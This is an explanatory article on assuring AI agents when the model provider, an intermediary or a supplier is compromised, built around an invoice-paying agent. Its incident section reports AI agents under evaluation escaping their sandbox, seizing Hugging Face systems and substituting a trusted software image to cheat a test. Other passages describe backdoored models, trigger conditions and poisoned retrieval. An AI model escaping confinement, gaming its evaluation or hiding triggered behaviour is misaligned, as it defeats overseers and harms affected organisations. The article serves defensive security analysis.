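# AI agent assurance when the model provider is compromised

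## Agent assurance and what it takes on trust

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools through which it can act, such as by sending payments or changing files. Agent assurance is the evidence and argument that justify confidence in a stated property of an agent, for instance that it pays only approved invoices. Most organisations that use agents rent the model from a provider, the company that trains or serves it, and the provider also supplies much of the evidence about the agent. Provider compromise means that someone acting against the organisation (an intruder, a disloyal employee, a corrupted supplier) controls some part of the provider's systems, keys, staff or suppliers. The evidence may then be false even though it looks correct.

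Suppose a firm has an agent that reads and pays suppliers' invoices, and an auditor asks how the firm knows the agent is under control. The firm's security lead shows the auditor the model name that the provider returns with each response, a screenshot of the provider's console with the safety filters switched on, and six months of activity logs exported from the same console. All three pieces of evidence come from the provider's machines. An intruder with enough access to those machines could serve another model under the same name, switch off the filters while the console still shows them on, and delete log entries, and the evidence would still look consistent. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event defeats several controls that people had assumed were independent.

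### Claims and controls

NIST, the US standards institute, defines assurance in its glossary as "grounds for justified confidence" in a claim, and adds that assurance is relative to specific claims and rests on credible evidence. A control does something, such as block a request, while an assurance claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the filter screened every request between January and June". The filter may have worked perfectly while the firm had no good grounds for saying so, or it may have been off the whole time while a screenshot showed no problem. Improving the filter does little to support the claim if the only evidence still comes from the filter's vendor.

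The screenshot does support a weaker claim, that the provider's console displayed the filter as on. To conclude that the filter was on, the auditor has to assume that the console showed its true state. This is a trust assumption, something that must be true for the claim to hold but that nobody has checked. Trust assumptions are unavoidable, but they should be specific. *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security* states that "a trusted system must be trusted for something". For example, a firm can reasonably trust a provider to keep its service running without trusting its account of what the service did. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, distinguishes trust, which is a choice one makes about another system, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of that system. An auditor who accepts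 the screenshot has chosen to trust the console but has learned very little about whether it is trustworthy.

### From request to payment

The firm in the example is the deployer, which uses the agent and is responsible for what it does. The model provider trains or serves the model. A hosting platform stores model files or runs the model or the agent, and may be a different company. An intermediary (a reseller, router or gateway) relays requests between the deployer and the provider. Systems in which many agents interact may also have a governance service, a registry that identifies agents and enforces rules on who may contact or command them. Some papers call this service "the Provider", but it is unrelated to the model provider.

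In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent as a model inside two kinds of ordinary software. The harness runs a loop in which the model plans a step, the agent acts and the outcome comes back as new input. The scaffold gives the model access to tools, memory and other services. For example, when an invoice arrives, the harness combines the firm's standing instructions, the invoice text and a list of available tools into one prompt and sends it to the provider, perhaps through an intermediary. The provider's gateway authenticates the caller and passes the prompt to the servers that run the model. The model returns text containing a proposed tool call to pay a certain amount to a certain account. The payment goes out only after the harness turns that text into a request to the bank, signed with a payment key.

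The gap between an agent proposing an action and that action taking effect matters for everything a deployer can do on its own side. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) draws the boundary there, treating the model as an untrusted planner and keeping the payment key, mailbox and other credentials inside the application, where only a deterministic policy check can pass authority to a tool. An action gate is a component that receives every action the agent proposes and that alone can permit it. The attacker in that paper controls only content, such as a doctored web page or e-mail, and cannot change the code or the policy. The same boundary should work against a hostile provider, but only if the provider cannot reach the gate or the keys.

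The gate needs information about what the firm has authorised. The firm gives and proves permission to act through an authority path, which is a chain of people, devices, keys and channels. If payments above some sum require the finance director's consent, the path consists of her phone, her login, the approval app and the message that carries her answer. If the approval app belongs to the provider, the provider is part of the path.

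*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) divides a rented model service into five layers to show who controls what. The table shows those layers alongside the invoice example, for the common case where a deployer calls the provider's public interface.

| Layer | What it contains | Who controls it | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model supply | Training data, base models, safety training, customer-specific adaptations | Provider, with upstream suppliers | The model that reads the invoice |
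| Inference runtime | The serving engine, which batches and caches work for many customers | Provider | The computation that yields the proposed payment |
| Interface | The gateway that authenticates callers, applies content policies and bills | Provider | The model name and filter settings shown to the auditor |
| Context assembly | Application logic that builds the prompt and may run the agent loop | Deployer | The harness, the firm's instructions, the invoice text |
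| Output and downstream use | Answers shown to users, actions that tools execute | Whoever runs the tools | The transfer itself |

According to Zhou and colleagues, the interface is the customer's only way to see what the provider served and what it charged. All of the auditor's evidence came through that interface.

Other deployment arrangements divide control differently. In a private deployment, which is common in finance, healthcare and government, the model runs in an environment that the customer controls or audits. A customer who buys through a reseller cannot verify which model the reseller is actually serving without some further mechanism. In a decentralised deployment, parts of a single model may run on machines that belong to different parties. A firm that runs its agent on the provider's platform also gives the provider control of context assembly and any approval checkpoint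 built into the harness.

### The trusted computing base and the reference monitor

The claim determines which of these components have to work. A claim's trusted computing base is the set of components whose failure would break the claimed security property. "Trusted" means only that the claim depends on them, whether or not they deserve trust.

Suppose a firm claims that no payment above €10,000 leaves without the finance director's approval. If the firm runs its own action gate, the trusted computing base for this claim consists of the gate, the machine it runs on, the store that holds the payment key, and the authority path from the director. It excludes the model, because the gate blocks unapproved payments above that threshold whatever the model outputs. If the firm also claims that the contracted model read every invoice, the trusted computing base for that claim includes the provider's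 model store, serving engine, gateway and administrators, and probably the suppliers behind them. A gate on the firm's side removes none of these. The gate also wouldn't stop a €9,000 payment to the wrong account, because the amount is below the threshold.

Computer security worked out how to build such a gate long before language models. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on computers that people with different clearances had to share. The danger was a legitimate user who writes programs to seize the machine. The proposed answer was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that user may do. The mechanism that implements it has to meet three requirements:

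- nobody can tamper with it;
- it runs on every access, without exception;
- it is small enough for complete analysis and testing.

Anderson applied these requirements to a commercial Honeywell computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory, but it failed the requirement that the check always run, because it suspended the check whenever the operating system acted on the user's behalf. The operating system could not serve as the monitor either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to verify. From the deployer's side, a provider's safety filter also falls short, because the provider's administrators can change or bypass it and the deployer cannot examine it.

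In the same study, Anderson saw no way to certify that nobody had inserted a trap door, a hidden means of suspending the controls, into software that the manufacturer maintains and improves. Nearly all manufacturers did so at the time. He proposed gathering the security functions into one or a few modules and having security-cleared staff write them in a secure environment. Providers of rented models also maintain software that their customers cannot inspect, and a small gate controlled by the deployer follows the same reasoning. Anderson also noted that a monitor depends on reliable identification of users, physical protection and secure communications. Without these, even a perfect gate could accept a forged approval and send the money.

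Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), set out eight design principles for protection mechanisms, which they offered as warnings rather than absolute rules. Economy of mechanism asks for small, simple designs, since normal use does not reveal an unwanted way in. Complete mediation requires an authority check on every access to every object, and explicitly includes start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, which are the moments when operators are most tempted to switch checks off. Two further principles bear directly on providers:

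- Separation of privilege: a lock that needs two keys is sturdier than a lock that needs one, because different people or organisations can hold the keys and no single breach of trust then opens it.
- Least common mechanism: designers should minimise machinery that all users share and depend on, since it must satisfy every one of them. A large model provider is about as common a mechanism as one could design.

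They were also sceptical of relying on records of a break-in instead of preventing it. A forced filing cabinet shows damage, but a clever attacker who breaks into a computer can undo both the damage and the record of it. The same objection applies to the provider's activity log.

### Attestation

An attestation is a signed statement about what software or model is running, and another party can check it. In the scheme Birkholz and colleagues describe, an attester produces evidence about its own state, a verifier compares the evidence with reference values under a stated policy, and a relying party acts on the result. A bank's server, as the relying party, might refuse to transact with a machine that fails the comparison.

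In attestation, evidence about a component normally comes from something other than that component. When a computer starts, code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before running it, and the bootloader then measures the operating system's kernel. The lowest layer has nothing beneath it to measure it, so an outside endorser typically vouches for it. Every chain of attestation therefore rests on a trust assumption, though often a narrower one than "the provider is honest".

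The architecture also lets one entity play several roles at once. A provider could collect evidence about its own servers, appraise that evidence itself and send the deployer a signed verdict. The signature would show whose key signed the verdict, but not whether the verdict is true. Assurance therefore requires a separately administered verifier, meaning one whose staff, credentials, hosting and updates are outside the control of the party it checks.

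### Misbehaving models, cheating providers, captured providers

A model can misbehave even when its provider is honest. It may follow an instruction that someone hid in an invoice, or it may make a mistake. Defences for agents commonly assume an honest provider. *AgentBouncer* (2026) treats the provider as trusted, and *ToolGuardian* (2026) excludes compromise of the serving infrastructure from its threat model. These defences are sensible when the provider is honest, and their filters and logs do help.

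A provider may also cheat for profit. Zhou and colleagues give this a formal shape under the name service integrity. Let M be the model the customer contracted for and S whatever actually answers the requests. For every request x in the customer's workload, two conditions must hold:

D(S(x), M(x)) ≤ ε  and  c(S, x) = π(τ(x))

S(x) and M(x) are the probability distributions of the complete output, including reasoning text hidden from the customer. The distance between them, by an agreed measure D, must stay within ε, an allowance for harmless numerical differences between machines. The bill c must equal the published price π for the τ(x) tokens (the chunks of text by which providers charge) that the service actually consumed. A provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model breaks the first condition, and one that overstates the token count breaks the second. A customer who sees only individual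 outputs cannot detect either.

A provider under an attacker's control can break the same conditions as one that cheats to cut costs, but for different reasons. The cheating provider profits only over many requests, which leaves a pattern that statistical tests may detect, and it wants to keep its customers. An attacker who wants to redirect one payment needs only one false answer. The definition covers this case because it applies to every request, but a test that samples ordinary requests would probably miss it. Contracts and refunds deter a cheating provider but not an attacker. The taxonomy in *From Models to Services* has six classes of adversary, including "provider or intermediary", whose typical aims are to read customer data, substitute models and misreport usage, but it has no separate class for an outsider who has taken over the provider.

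### Where research has looked

Zhou and colleagues also measured how much attention each of these problems receives. They searched four bibliographic databases for work up to June 2026, screened 1,487 distinct records, followed citations in both directions and selected 120 studies: 52 attacks, 18 measurements or benchmarks, and 50 defences. One author coded every study by adversary and security goal, and a second independently coded 30 of them. Their agreement ranged from fair to very good depending on the question (Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.71 to 0.94).

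Behavioural integrity, meaning whether the model follows its policy and instructions, is the subject of 53 studies (44.2%). Service integrity, availability and cost, and accountability are together the subject of 16 (13.3%). The provider or an intermediary is the adversary in only 6 of the 70 attack and measurement studies. Three of those six concern a storage provider that reconstructs text from its numerical encoding, and just two examine providers that misreport what they serve.

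Of the 50 defences, 20 treat the provider as the adversary. Most of these try to stop a curious provider from reading the customer's data, which is worthwhile but would not have helped the auditor, whose problem was false evidence. By the paper's own grouping, only four check what the provider served. Customers cannot adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections without the provider's cooperation.

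The percentages describe this collection, not the whole field. The authors took only a representative sample of the very large literature on behavioural integrity but aimed for full coverage of other topics, so they say the true share of behavioural integrity work is at least 44.2%. Recent work is underrepresented, so the collection may be missing some newer studies of dishonest providers. However, the authors also searched specifically for provider misconduct, using terms such as "model identity verification" and "billing audit", and still found very little.

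Standards have much the same gap. Zhou and colleagues compared seven groups of frameworks and regulations, including NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the EU AI Act, and found that none requires that customers be able to verify which model processed a request. An auditor therefore cannot cite any of them when asking for proof of the model's identity from outside the provider.

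## What a compromised provider can do

The damage from a provider compromise depends on which part of the provider's systems the attacker can access and whether they can change anything there. For a deployer, write access matters more than theft. An attacker who can replace the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's output), or edit the text that reaches the model, can change which payments the invoice agent proposes. Stealing a copy of the weights harms the provider but doesn't change how the agent behaves.

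### Powers at each point

An attacker with write access to the model store can serve a model that has lost its safety training. In an experiment that Zhou and colleagues review, researchers undid the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than $0.20, using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers adapt a model with their own examples. The model is several generations old, but the researchers had only a customer's access. An attacker inside the provider could skip the checks on customers' training data.

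The serving software sits between the model and the customer, so whoever controls it can read every prompt and write an answer without running the model. The firm's harness cannot distinguish a forged proposal to pay €8,000 to a new account from one the model produced. Even thorough evaluations of the model do not protect against this attack.

An attacker can also add instructions without changing the weights. A provider can place a hidden system prompt, which contains standing instructions, ahead of whatever the customer sends. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any retrieved documents as one sequence of tokens, and according to Zhou and colleagues, nothing in current models enforces their order of priority. The attacker's instructions would join the same sequence, perhaps only for a single request from one customer. The provider's safety filters usually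 run on its own machines too, so the attacker can switch them off.

Some providers also run tools for their customers and store the access tokens those tools need. If the firm has connected its mailbox this way, the attacker can read and send its mail without involving the agent. An attacker who controls the account system can issue new keys or add an administrator. If the finance director approves payments in the provider's app, the attacker can also approve them in her name. Finally, providers distribute software that customers run on their own computers, such as client libraries and desktop agents, and an attacker who controls that channel can put code on the deployer's computers.

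| Point of control | What compromise permits | Control that fails | What the deployer would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | A changed model answers under the old name | The provider's safety training and pre-release tests | The usual model name; perhaps odd behaviour, if the change affects ordinary requests |
| Serving software | Reading every prompt; sending answers that no model produced | Encryption in transit, which ends at the provider; all testing of the model | Well-formed answers |
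| Hidden system prompts and safety filters | Extra instructions for chosen customers or requests; filters off | Content policy; the deployer's own instructions to the model | A console that still shows the filters as on |
| Hosted tools and stored credentials | Direct action in the deployer's mailbox, files or accounts | Approval steps and action gates, which the stored credentials bypass | Unexplained entries in the mail server's or bank's own records |
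| Logs and usage reports | Missing, altered or invented entries; false bills | Audit, alerts and billing checks that use the provider's data | Nothing, unless the deployer keeps a separate record to compare |
| Accounts and sign-in | New keys and administrators; approvals in someone else's name | Login, second factors and approval in the provider's app | Possibly an unfamiliar key or session, if the console lists it |
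| Update channel | The attacker's code on the deployer's machines | Signature checks, if the attacker holds the signing key; local controls on the same machine | A routine update |

Zhou and colleagues assume that a hostile provider sees everything inside its own systems but not the customer's local state. That assumption is harder to maintain when the provider stores credentials or supplies updates. Even if a firm runs its own action gate and the gate works properly, it cannot stop the provider from using a mailbox token stored with the provider, and a malicious update may replace the gate. The other powers in the table leave the gate in place, but an attacker can still send it false proposals that fall within its limits.

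### Routes in

An outside intruder starts from whatever the provider exposes to the internet, and how far they get depends largely on how well the provider has separated its internal systems. An insider already has some internal access. A support employee may be able to read customers' conversations and a release engineer may be able to change the serving software, and both would leave log entries that look like ordinary work. Access to training gives the broadest reach. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) notes that a model's original developer has unusual scope to plant a backdoor (hidden behaviour triggered by a chosen condition) because the developer controls training, saved versions, evaluation and the record of the model's origin.

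A supplier's access depends on what it supplies. Whoever writes a software library may be able to affect the serving engine, and whoever compiles a training dataset may be able to affect the weights, but an analytics company has only the data that the provider sends it. A dishonest intermediary can read prompts, alter answers and swap one model for another without access to the provider's systems, because everything the firm sends and receives passes through it. It can do this even when the provider is working correctly.

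Legal or state compulsion can compromise a provider without a break-in. An order to the company can in principle reach any layer its staff can operate, including signing keys. Staff would carry out the order with valid credentials, so there would be no intrusion to detect. If the order also demands secrecy, the provider cannot warn its customers. The main limit on such orders is jurisdiction, and a verifier subject to the same state as the provider might receive the same order.

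### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Hugging Face hosts model files and datasets that organisations publish and download. The intruders in July 2026 were AI agents that OpenAI was testing. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. An internal research model was behind most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol had a smaller part. Starting on 8 July, agents escaped their isolated test environment through a flaw in Artifactory, a service that supplied their software packages.

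They wanted the answers to the test. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the platform's conclusion that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat the evaluation, after the agents had inferred that Hugging Face might host its reference solutions. OpenAI's report gives this sequence:

- On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that the accounts could write to the platform, and shared them with other agents.
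- On 11 July agents published datasets that made Hugging Face's own processing systems disclose credentials and later run the agents' commands. Before midnight the agents had full control of a production machine.
- By 12 July they had administrator-level access in several clusters (groups of machines managed together), less than 13 hours after first running code on a single worker. They also used a token forged from Hugging Face's signing material to download a 731 MB private file from a user's account.
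- On 13 July they changed a private source-code repository, opened a draft proposal to merge the change and set off the automated build process. The change never reached a release.

The agents ran code on 41 production workers that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July, including roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, reports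 that most of the actions failed. A Hugging Face employee told her that the agents made every destructive call to the cloud service in a simulation mode.

Users learned of the intrusion on 16 July, three days after it ended. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described access to internal datasets and service credentials, and advised users to replace their access tokens. Hugging Face did not yet know which model had powered the agents. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, its staff connected the alert to the intrusion on 20 July, and it told the public on 21 July.

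In the same disclosure, Hugging Face said it had "found no evidence of tampering with public, user-facing models, datasets, or Spaces" (Spaces are applications that the platform hosts) and had verified that its container images and published packages were clean. These findings came from Hugging Face itself, which used logs from systems that the intruders had entered.

Outsiders could check a small part of this. A firm that had downloaded a model before 9 July could compare its copy with the current file, for example by computing a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes. A firm that first downloaded the model on 12 July had no earlier copy to compare, so it would have needed a digest that the model's publisher supplied outside the platform. A digest shown on the platform would not be enough, because an intruder able to replace the file might be able to replace the digest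 too. Ordinary users could not inspect the platform's access logs or other customers' private files.

OpenAI's report gives a second account, based partly on records from the agents' side. The two companies' evidence overlapped on at least one point. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. OpenAI also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings. This is stronger evidence than one company's word, though OpenAI was hardly a neutral source on what its own agents had done.

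Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a finding that no unauthorised package shipped does not mean that no write access existed. The agents clearly had write access, since they held user tokens that could write, published their own datasets and edited private source code. They were looking for test answers and had no evident reason to alter popular models, so the platform's statement is probably true. An intruder who wanted to alter a popular model would already have had much of the access required.

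First accounts of an intrusion also change. Hugging Face published its technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Two days later, Forlini reports, the company amended its account to make clear that the cloud service Modal had not itself been breached. The agents had used an endpoint that one of Modal's customers had left unsecured.

In the same episode, agents compromised part of a model provider. In late June they gained administrator rights over OpenAI's internal Artifactory service. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. From 9 July an agent made the service store a software image the agent had chosen under a trusted image's name, so any machine requesting the trusted image could have received the substitute. This is the update-channel power in the table. OpenAI found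 no evidence that any machine ran the substitute.

On 19 July, other agents took administrator control of a cloud cluster and obtained tokens for OpenAI's secrets-management service. All of this happened in a research environment, and OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or products. Its customers have to take that report on trust, much as Hugging Face's users do.

### Suppliers and business systems

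A breach at a model provider's supplier can lead to an attack on a deployer's authority path even if it never touches a model. In November 2025 an attacker exported data from Mixpanel, which supplied web analytics for the site where OpenAI's customers manage their use of its models. Shrivastava (2025) reports in *OpenAI API's analytics provider faces data breach* that the data included names, e-mail addresses, approximate locations and organisation identifiers, but according to OpenAI no prompts, usage data or keys. Mixpanel told OpenAI of the intrusion on 9 November and handed over the affected dataset on 25 November. OpenAI warned customers to expect phishing. An attacker who knows who administers a firm's account can forge a more convincing message from the provider.

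In October 2026 the start-up Cathedral claimed to have broken into Anthropic, which trains the Claude models. Cathedral had taken part in Anthropic's bug bounty programme. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's researchers tried for several days without success, then deployed AI agents that got in within 12 hours through flaws in third-party business software. The agents saw meeting transcripts, salary information and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, human-resources and IT systems, and to contact details and basic account records of some customers and partners.

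These reports do not place the intruders in the systems that serve Claude. Anthropic stated that the intruders did not access source code or model weights. RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили защиту за 12 часов*, which relays the Washington Post, adds that they did not reach users' prompts or Claude's answers, and that Anthropic switched off the vulnerable software until its makers confirmed the repairs. The case is therefore evidence that a corrupted or careless supplier can let intruders into a provider's offices, but not that anyone tampered with a served model. Once again, the account of how far the breach went comes from the provider. Anthropic's monitoring flagged part of the activity before Cathedral reported it, which gives that account some support, but Anthropic also accused Cathedral of failing to disclose everything it had done.

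### Intermediaries that hold keys or relay requests

OpenCode makes a widely used agent for programmers. Its Console service stored a team's keys for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google in one place and attached them to each request, so team members never handled them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google*, intruders broke into an old system that OpenCode was about to retire on the night of 16 October 2026, and the break-in may have exposed the saved keys. OpenCode said 1.4% of Console users were affected.

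Customers noticed the OpenCode incident through spending alerts and unauthorised charges on their accounts with the model providers, according to UA.News' *Incident at OpenCode Console affected 1.4% of users*, which relays TechCrunch. The charges they reported were mostly in the hundreds of dollars and in several cases above $1,000. Anthropic and Google blocked keys that they believed the intruders had. OpenCode called the incident a large-scale distillation attack, meaning that someone used the models' answers to train another model, but experts questioned whether anyone had established that. The alerts worked because the intruders had compromised OpenCode, an intermediary, and not the model providers that billed the customers. Intruders who controlled a provider's usage reports could have hidden the charges.

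In a similar case in August 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from Drift, a sales-chat service owned by Salesloft, to export data from customers' accounts at Salesforce, a separate company. Such a token usually works without a password or a second login step. A deployer that connects an agent to its customer database through another company's service should assume that a breach of that service gives attackers whatever access to the database the token allows.

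In both of these cases outsiders robbed the intermediary, but an intermediary may also be dishonest. Like a provider, a reseller can cheat customers on which model they get or how much they are billed. Overcharging is easier with models that reason before answering, because customers pay for reasoning text that they can't see or count. In one study that Zhou and colleagues review, these hidden tokens often outnumbered the visible answer by more than ten to one. If an answer takes 200 tokens and the hidden reasoning takes 2,000, a reseller who adds 400 invented tokens raises the bill by 18%.

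Auditors have also found evidence of substitution outside the laboratory, in commercial endpoints whose answers differ from those of the model they advertise. These differences may come from cost-cutting or careless configuration, and they do not establish an intent to harm the customer. There is less evidence of intermediaries rewriting an agent's actions. The 25 classes of attack that Zhou and colleagues list include model substitution and inflated usage, but none covers changing a proposed tool call on its way back to the customer. An intermediary is still able to make such a change, because ordinary encryption protects the text on its way to and from the intermediary but leaves it readable there. Deployers should plan for this, although the published evidence concerns fraud over price and quality.

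### Backdoored models

A provider, or anyone who can alter its weights, might prefer a model that passes every ordinary test. Matsuoka writes the behaviour of a backdoored system as a conditional policy:

p(a | x, e, m, h) = p_mal(a | x, e, m, h) when T(x, e, m, h) = 1

p(a | x, e, m, h) = p_benign(a | x, e, m, h) when T(x, e, m, h) = 0

Here a is the system's output or action, x the current input, e the system's surroundings (such as retrieved documents and tool descriptions), m its stored memory and h the state of the harness. The trigger T is 1 when its condition is met and 0 otherwise. The attacker wants the malicious policy to succeed when T is 1 and the system to remain useful when T is 0, with as few accidental activations as possible. In the invoice agent, T might be 1 only when a particular supplier's name appears together with a particular payment tool, and the model would then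 change the account number.

Testing is a weak defence against triggers of this sort. Suppose one invoice in 100,000 meets the condition and the firm tests the agent on 10,000 invoices drawn at random. The chance that the test includes no triggering invoice is (1 − 0.00001)^10,000, or about 90%. Matsuoka adds that a trigger can depend on which tools the agent has, or on what has accumulated over several turns of conversation, so a clean result in a chat window does not show that the same model is safe in a different harness.

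Laboratory work supports the separate parts of this threat. Zhou and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors that researchers had deliberately trained into a model survived standard safety training. An attacker can get a similar effect without changing the weights. In PoisonedRAG, which they also review, researchers added five malicious texts per target question to a knowledge base of millions of documents, and the attack succeeded about 90% of the time. A provider that hosts a customer's document store or agent memory could plant instructions there without altering the model.

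Zhou and colleagues also report a scan of Hugging Face that found 91 malicious models and nine malicious dataset-loading scripts that run code as soon as someone loads them. This is conventional malware, cruder than a backdoor in the weights. Inspecting the loading code can find it, whereas a backdoor in the weights is spread through millions or billions of numbers that nobody can read as instructions.

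Matsuoka grades the evidence for each step of an attack as controlled experiments (level A), observations of real systems without established malice (level B), confirmed incidents (level C) or unsupported hypotheses (level D). Even if every step has level A evidence, the full sequence remains hypothetical until someone observes it. In the evidence he reviewed up to 5 August 2026, he found no public record of a complete attack in which a dormant implant spread through a population of agents, a trigger activated it and the agents then did correlated damage. This is only modest reassurance, because Matsuoka describes his review as selective and a successful backdoor is hard to notice.

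Some of these steps would be easier for a compromised provider than for other attackers. It already supplies the same model to many customers, so it doesn't need an implant that spreads from agent to agent. The harm to each customer still depends on what the agent can do there. Matsuoka observes that a model on an isolated local machine cannot send data out, whatever its weights contain, while a merely gullible model with broad permissions can cause serious damage. Replacing the model may not end the attack, because any instructions the compromised model wrote into the agent's memory or configuration files will still be there when the firm connects a clean model.

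## Finding which assurances depend on the provider

A deployer that knows what a hostile provider can do still has to work out which of its own claims would survive. The claims themselves rarely give this away. "The finance director approves all large payments" does not mention a provider, yet the only evidence for it may be a record in the provider's app. The following procedure finds such dependence one claim at a time:

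1. Write the claim as a sentence that a test could prove false.
2. List the evidence that currently supports it.
3. Trace each item of evidence to the people, keys, hosts and software updates that could make it false.
4. Suppose that the provider is hostile, and strike out every item it could have falsified.
5. Rewrite the claim to cover only what the remaining evidence supports, and attach the conditions that still have to hold.

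The first step rules out assurances that no test could refute, such as "The agent is under control." "No payment above $5,000 leaves without approval" passes because someone can attempt an unapproved payment above that amount and watch the bank account.

Tracing takes the most work because each dependency usually leads to others. A log on the firm's own server can still depend on the provider through whoever administers the server, the service they sign in through, the way they reset a lost password, or the source of the updates they install. The firm can stop tracing at a component it decides to trust without checking, which it then records as a trust assumption.

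The analysis assumes that an attacker can control every message, signature and calculation from the provider's systems, including on the day of the audit. It does not assume that the attacker also controls the firm's own machines, unless the trace revealed a way into them. This scenario does not have to be likely, because the aim is to learn which claims would fail if it happened. The result resembles the table of lost guarantees in SecureClaw, a security design for agents.

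### An invented example

Suppose a firm's agent pays 1,000 supplier invoices a month. It needs the finance director's consent to pay more than $5,000 on one invoice or more than $50,000 in a day. The firm, the figures and the three arrangements below are invented.

- **All controls at the provider.** The provider's platform runs the agent, holds the payment key, applies the limits, collects approvals in its app and keeps the log.
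- **Gate.** An action gate on the firm's own server holds the payment key, the limits and a list of suppliers' bank accounts. It pays only accounts on that list and logs every proposal. The director still approves in the provider's app.
- **Gate, verifier and separate approval.** The bank pays only if both the gate and a separately administered verifier have signed. The verifier receives its own copy of each proposal, compares it with the purchase order, checks the limits and approvals again, and keeps its own log. The director approves through a channel that the provider does not run.

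The firm's main claim is that no payment above $5,000, and no payment that takes the day's total above $50,000, leaves its account unless the finance director has approved the amount and the payee. This is how the evidence for that claim looks in the gate arrangement:

| Evidence | What could make it false | If the provider is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| The gate's log of permitted and refused payments | The gate's administrators, their sign-in service, the gate's host and its source of updates | Stands, unless one of these leads back to the provider |
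| The director's approvals, as the provider's app records them | The provider's staff, servers and signing keys | Strike out |
| The provider's monthly report that the agent kept to its limits | The same | Strike out |
| A test in which staff sent the gate an unapproved $5,001 payment and it refused | The testers; any update to the gate since then | Stands for the tested version |
| The bank's statement | The bank; whoever controls the firm's online banking | Stands, but does not show who approved |

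After the striking out, the claim reads: "The gate refuses any payment beyond the limits that arrives without an approval from the provider's app, provided that nobody has tampered with the gate, its host or its updates, and that the bank accepts only the gate's key." The claim no longer mentions the finance director. It is much weaker than the original, but the firm can defend it and use it to see what needs fixing. If all the controls were at the provider, the bank statement would be the only evidence left, and the firm could claim little more than that it knows what it paid.

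### Minimal cut sets

A cut set is a group of failures that together defeat a claim. It is minimal if every failure in it is needed to defeat the claim. One claim can have several minimal cut sets of different sizes, and those with a single member deserve attention first. The table lists the minimal cut sets for four of the firm's claims, with each set in braces.

| Claim | All controls at the provider | Gate | Gate, verifier and separate approval |
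|---|---|---|---|
| The director approved every payment beyond the limits | {provider} | {provider}, {gate} | {approval channel}, {gate, verifier} |
| Every payment matches an invoice for something the firm ordered | {provider} | {provider}, {gate} | {provider, verifier}, {gate, verifier} |
| At least one unaltered log shows what the agent proposed before each payment | {provider} | {provider, gate} | {provider, gate, verifier} |
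| The contracted model read every invoice | {provider} | {provider} | {provider} |

The table leaves out the bank and a director whom someone has deceived, which threaten the approval claim in all three arrangements.

Adding the gate does not protect the approval claim. A hostile provider can still forge the director's consent in its app, and an intruder who controls the gate can now use the payment key without any consent. Suppose, for illustration, that in a given year the provider has a 2% chance of compromise and the gate 1%. If the two are independent, the chance that the approval claim fails rises from 2% to 1 − (0.98 × 0.99), or 2.98%. The gate still limits the damage from a forged approval, which can only send money to an account on the supplier list. But the firm gets most of the benefit only when it also moves the approval out of the provider's app.

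Fraud within the gate's limits can also add up. A hostile provider could use up the $50,000 daily limit by proposing ten false $5,000 payments a day to listed suppliers, one of which might be working with the attacker. Since the firm pays about 48 invoices each working day, genuine suppliers would soon complain, so a patient attacker would probably take less. The verifier addresses this by comparing each payment with a purchase order. The claim about which model read the invoices still depends on the provider alone.

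### The cost of a hidden shared dependency

The claim about logs looks much safer in the gate arrangement, since an attacker has to alter both the provider's log and the gate's. With the same illustrative figures, and assuming independence, the yearly chance of losing both is

0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, or 0.02%.

Now suppose that 30% of provider compromises also take the gate, perhaps because the gate installs a software library that the provider publishes. The chance becomes

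0.02 × 0.30 = 0.006, or 0.6%.

This is thirty times as high, although neither component has become weaker on its own. The gate's total chance of compromise is still 1%, but six in ten of those compromises now coincide with a compromise of the provider. Halving the provider's own risk would lower the chance that both are compromised to 0.3%. Cutting the overlap from 30% to 3% would lower it to 0.06%, so a firm may gain more by finding the shared library than by choosing a somewhat more secure provider. The 30% is a guess, and a real firm would have little basis for a better number, but it can still look for the mechanisms that would make the overlap large.

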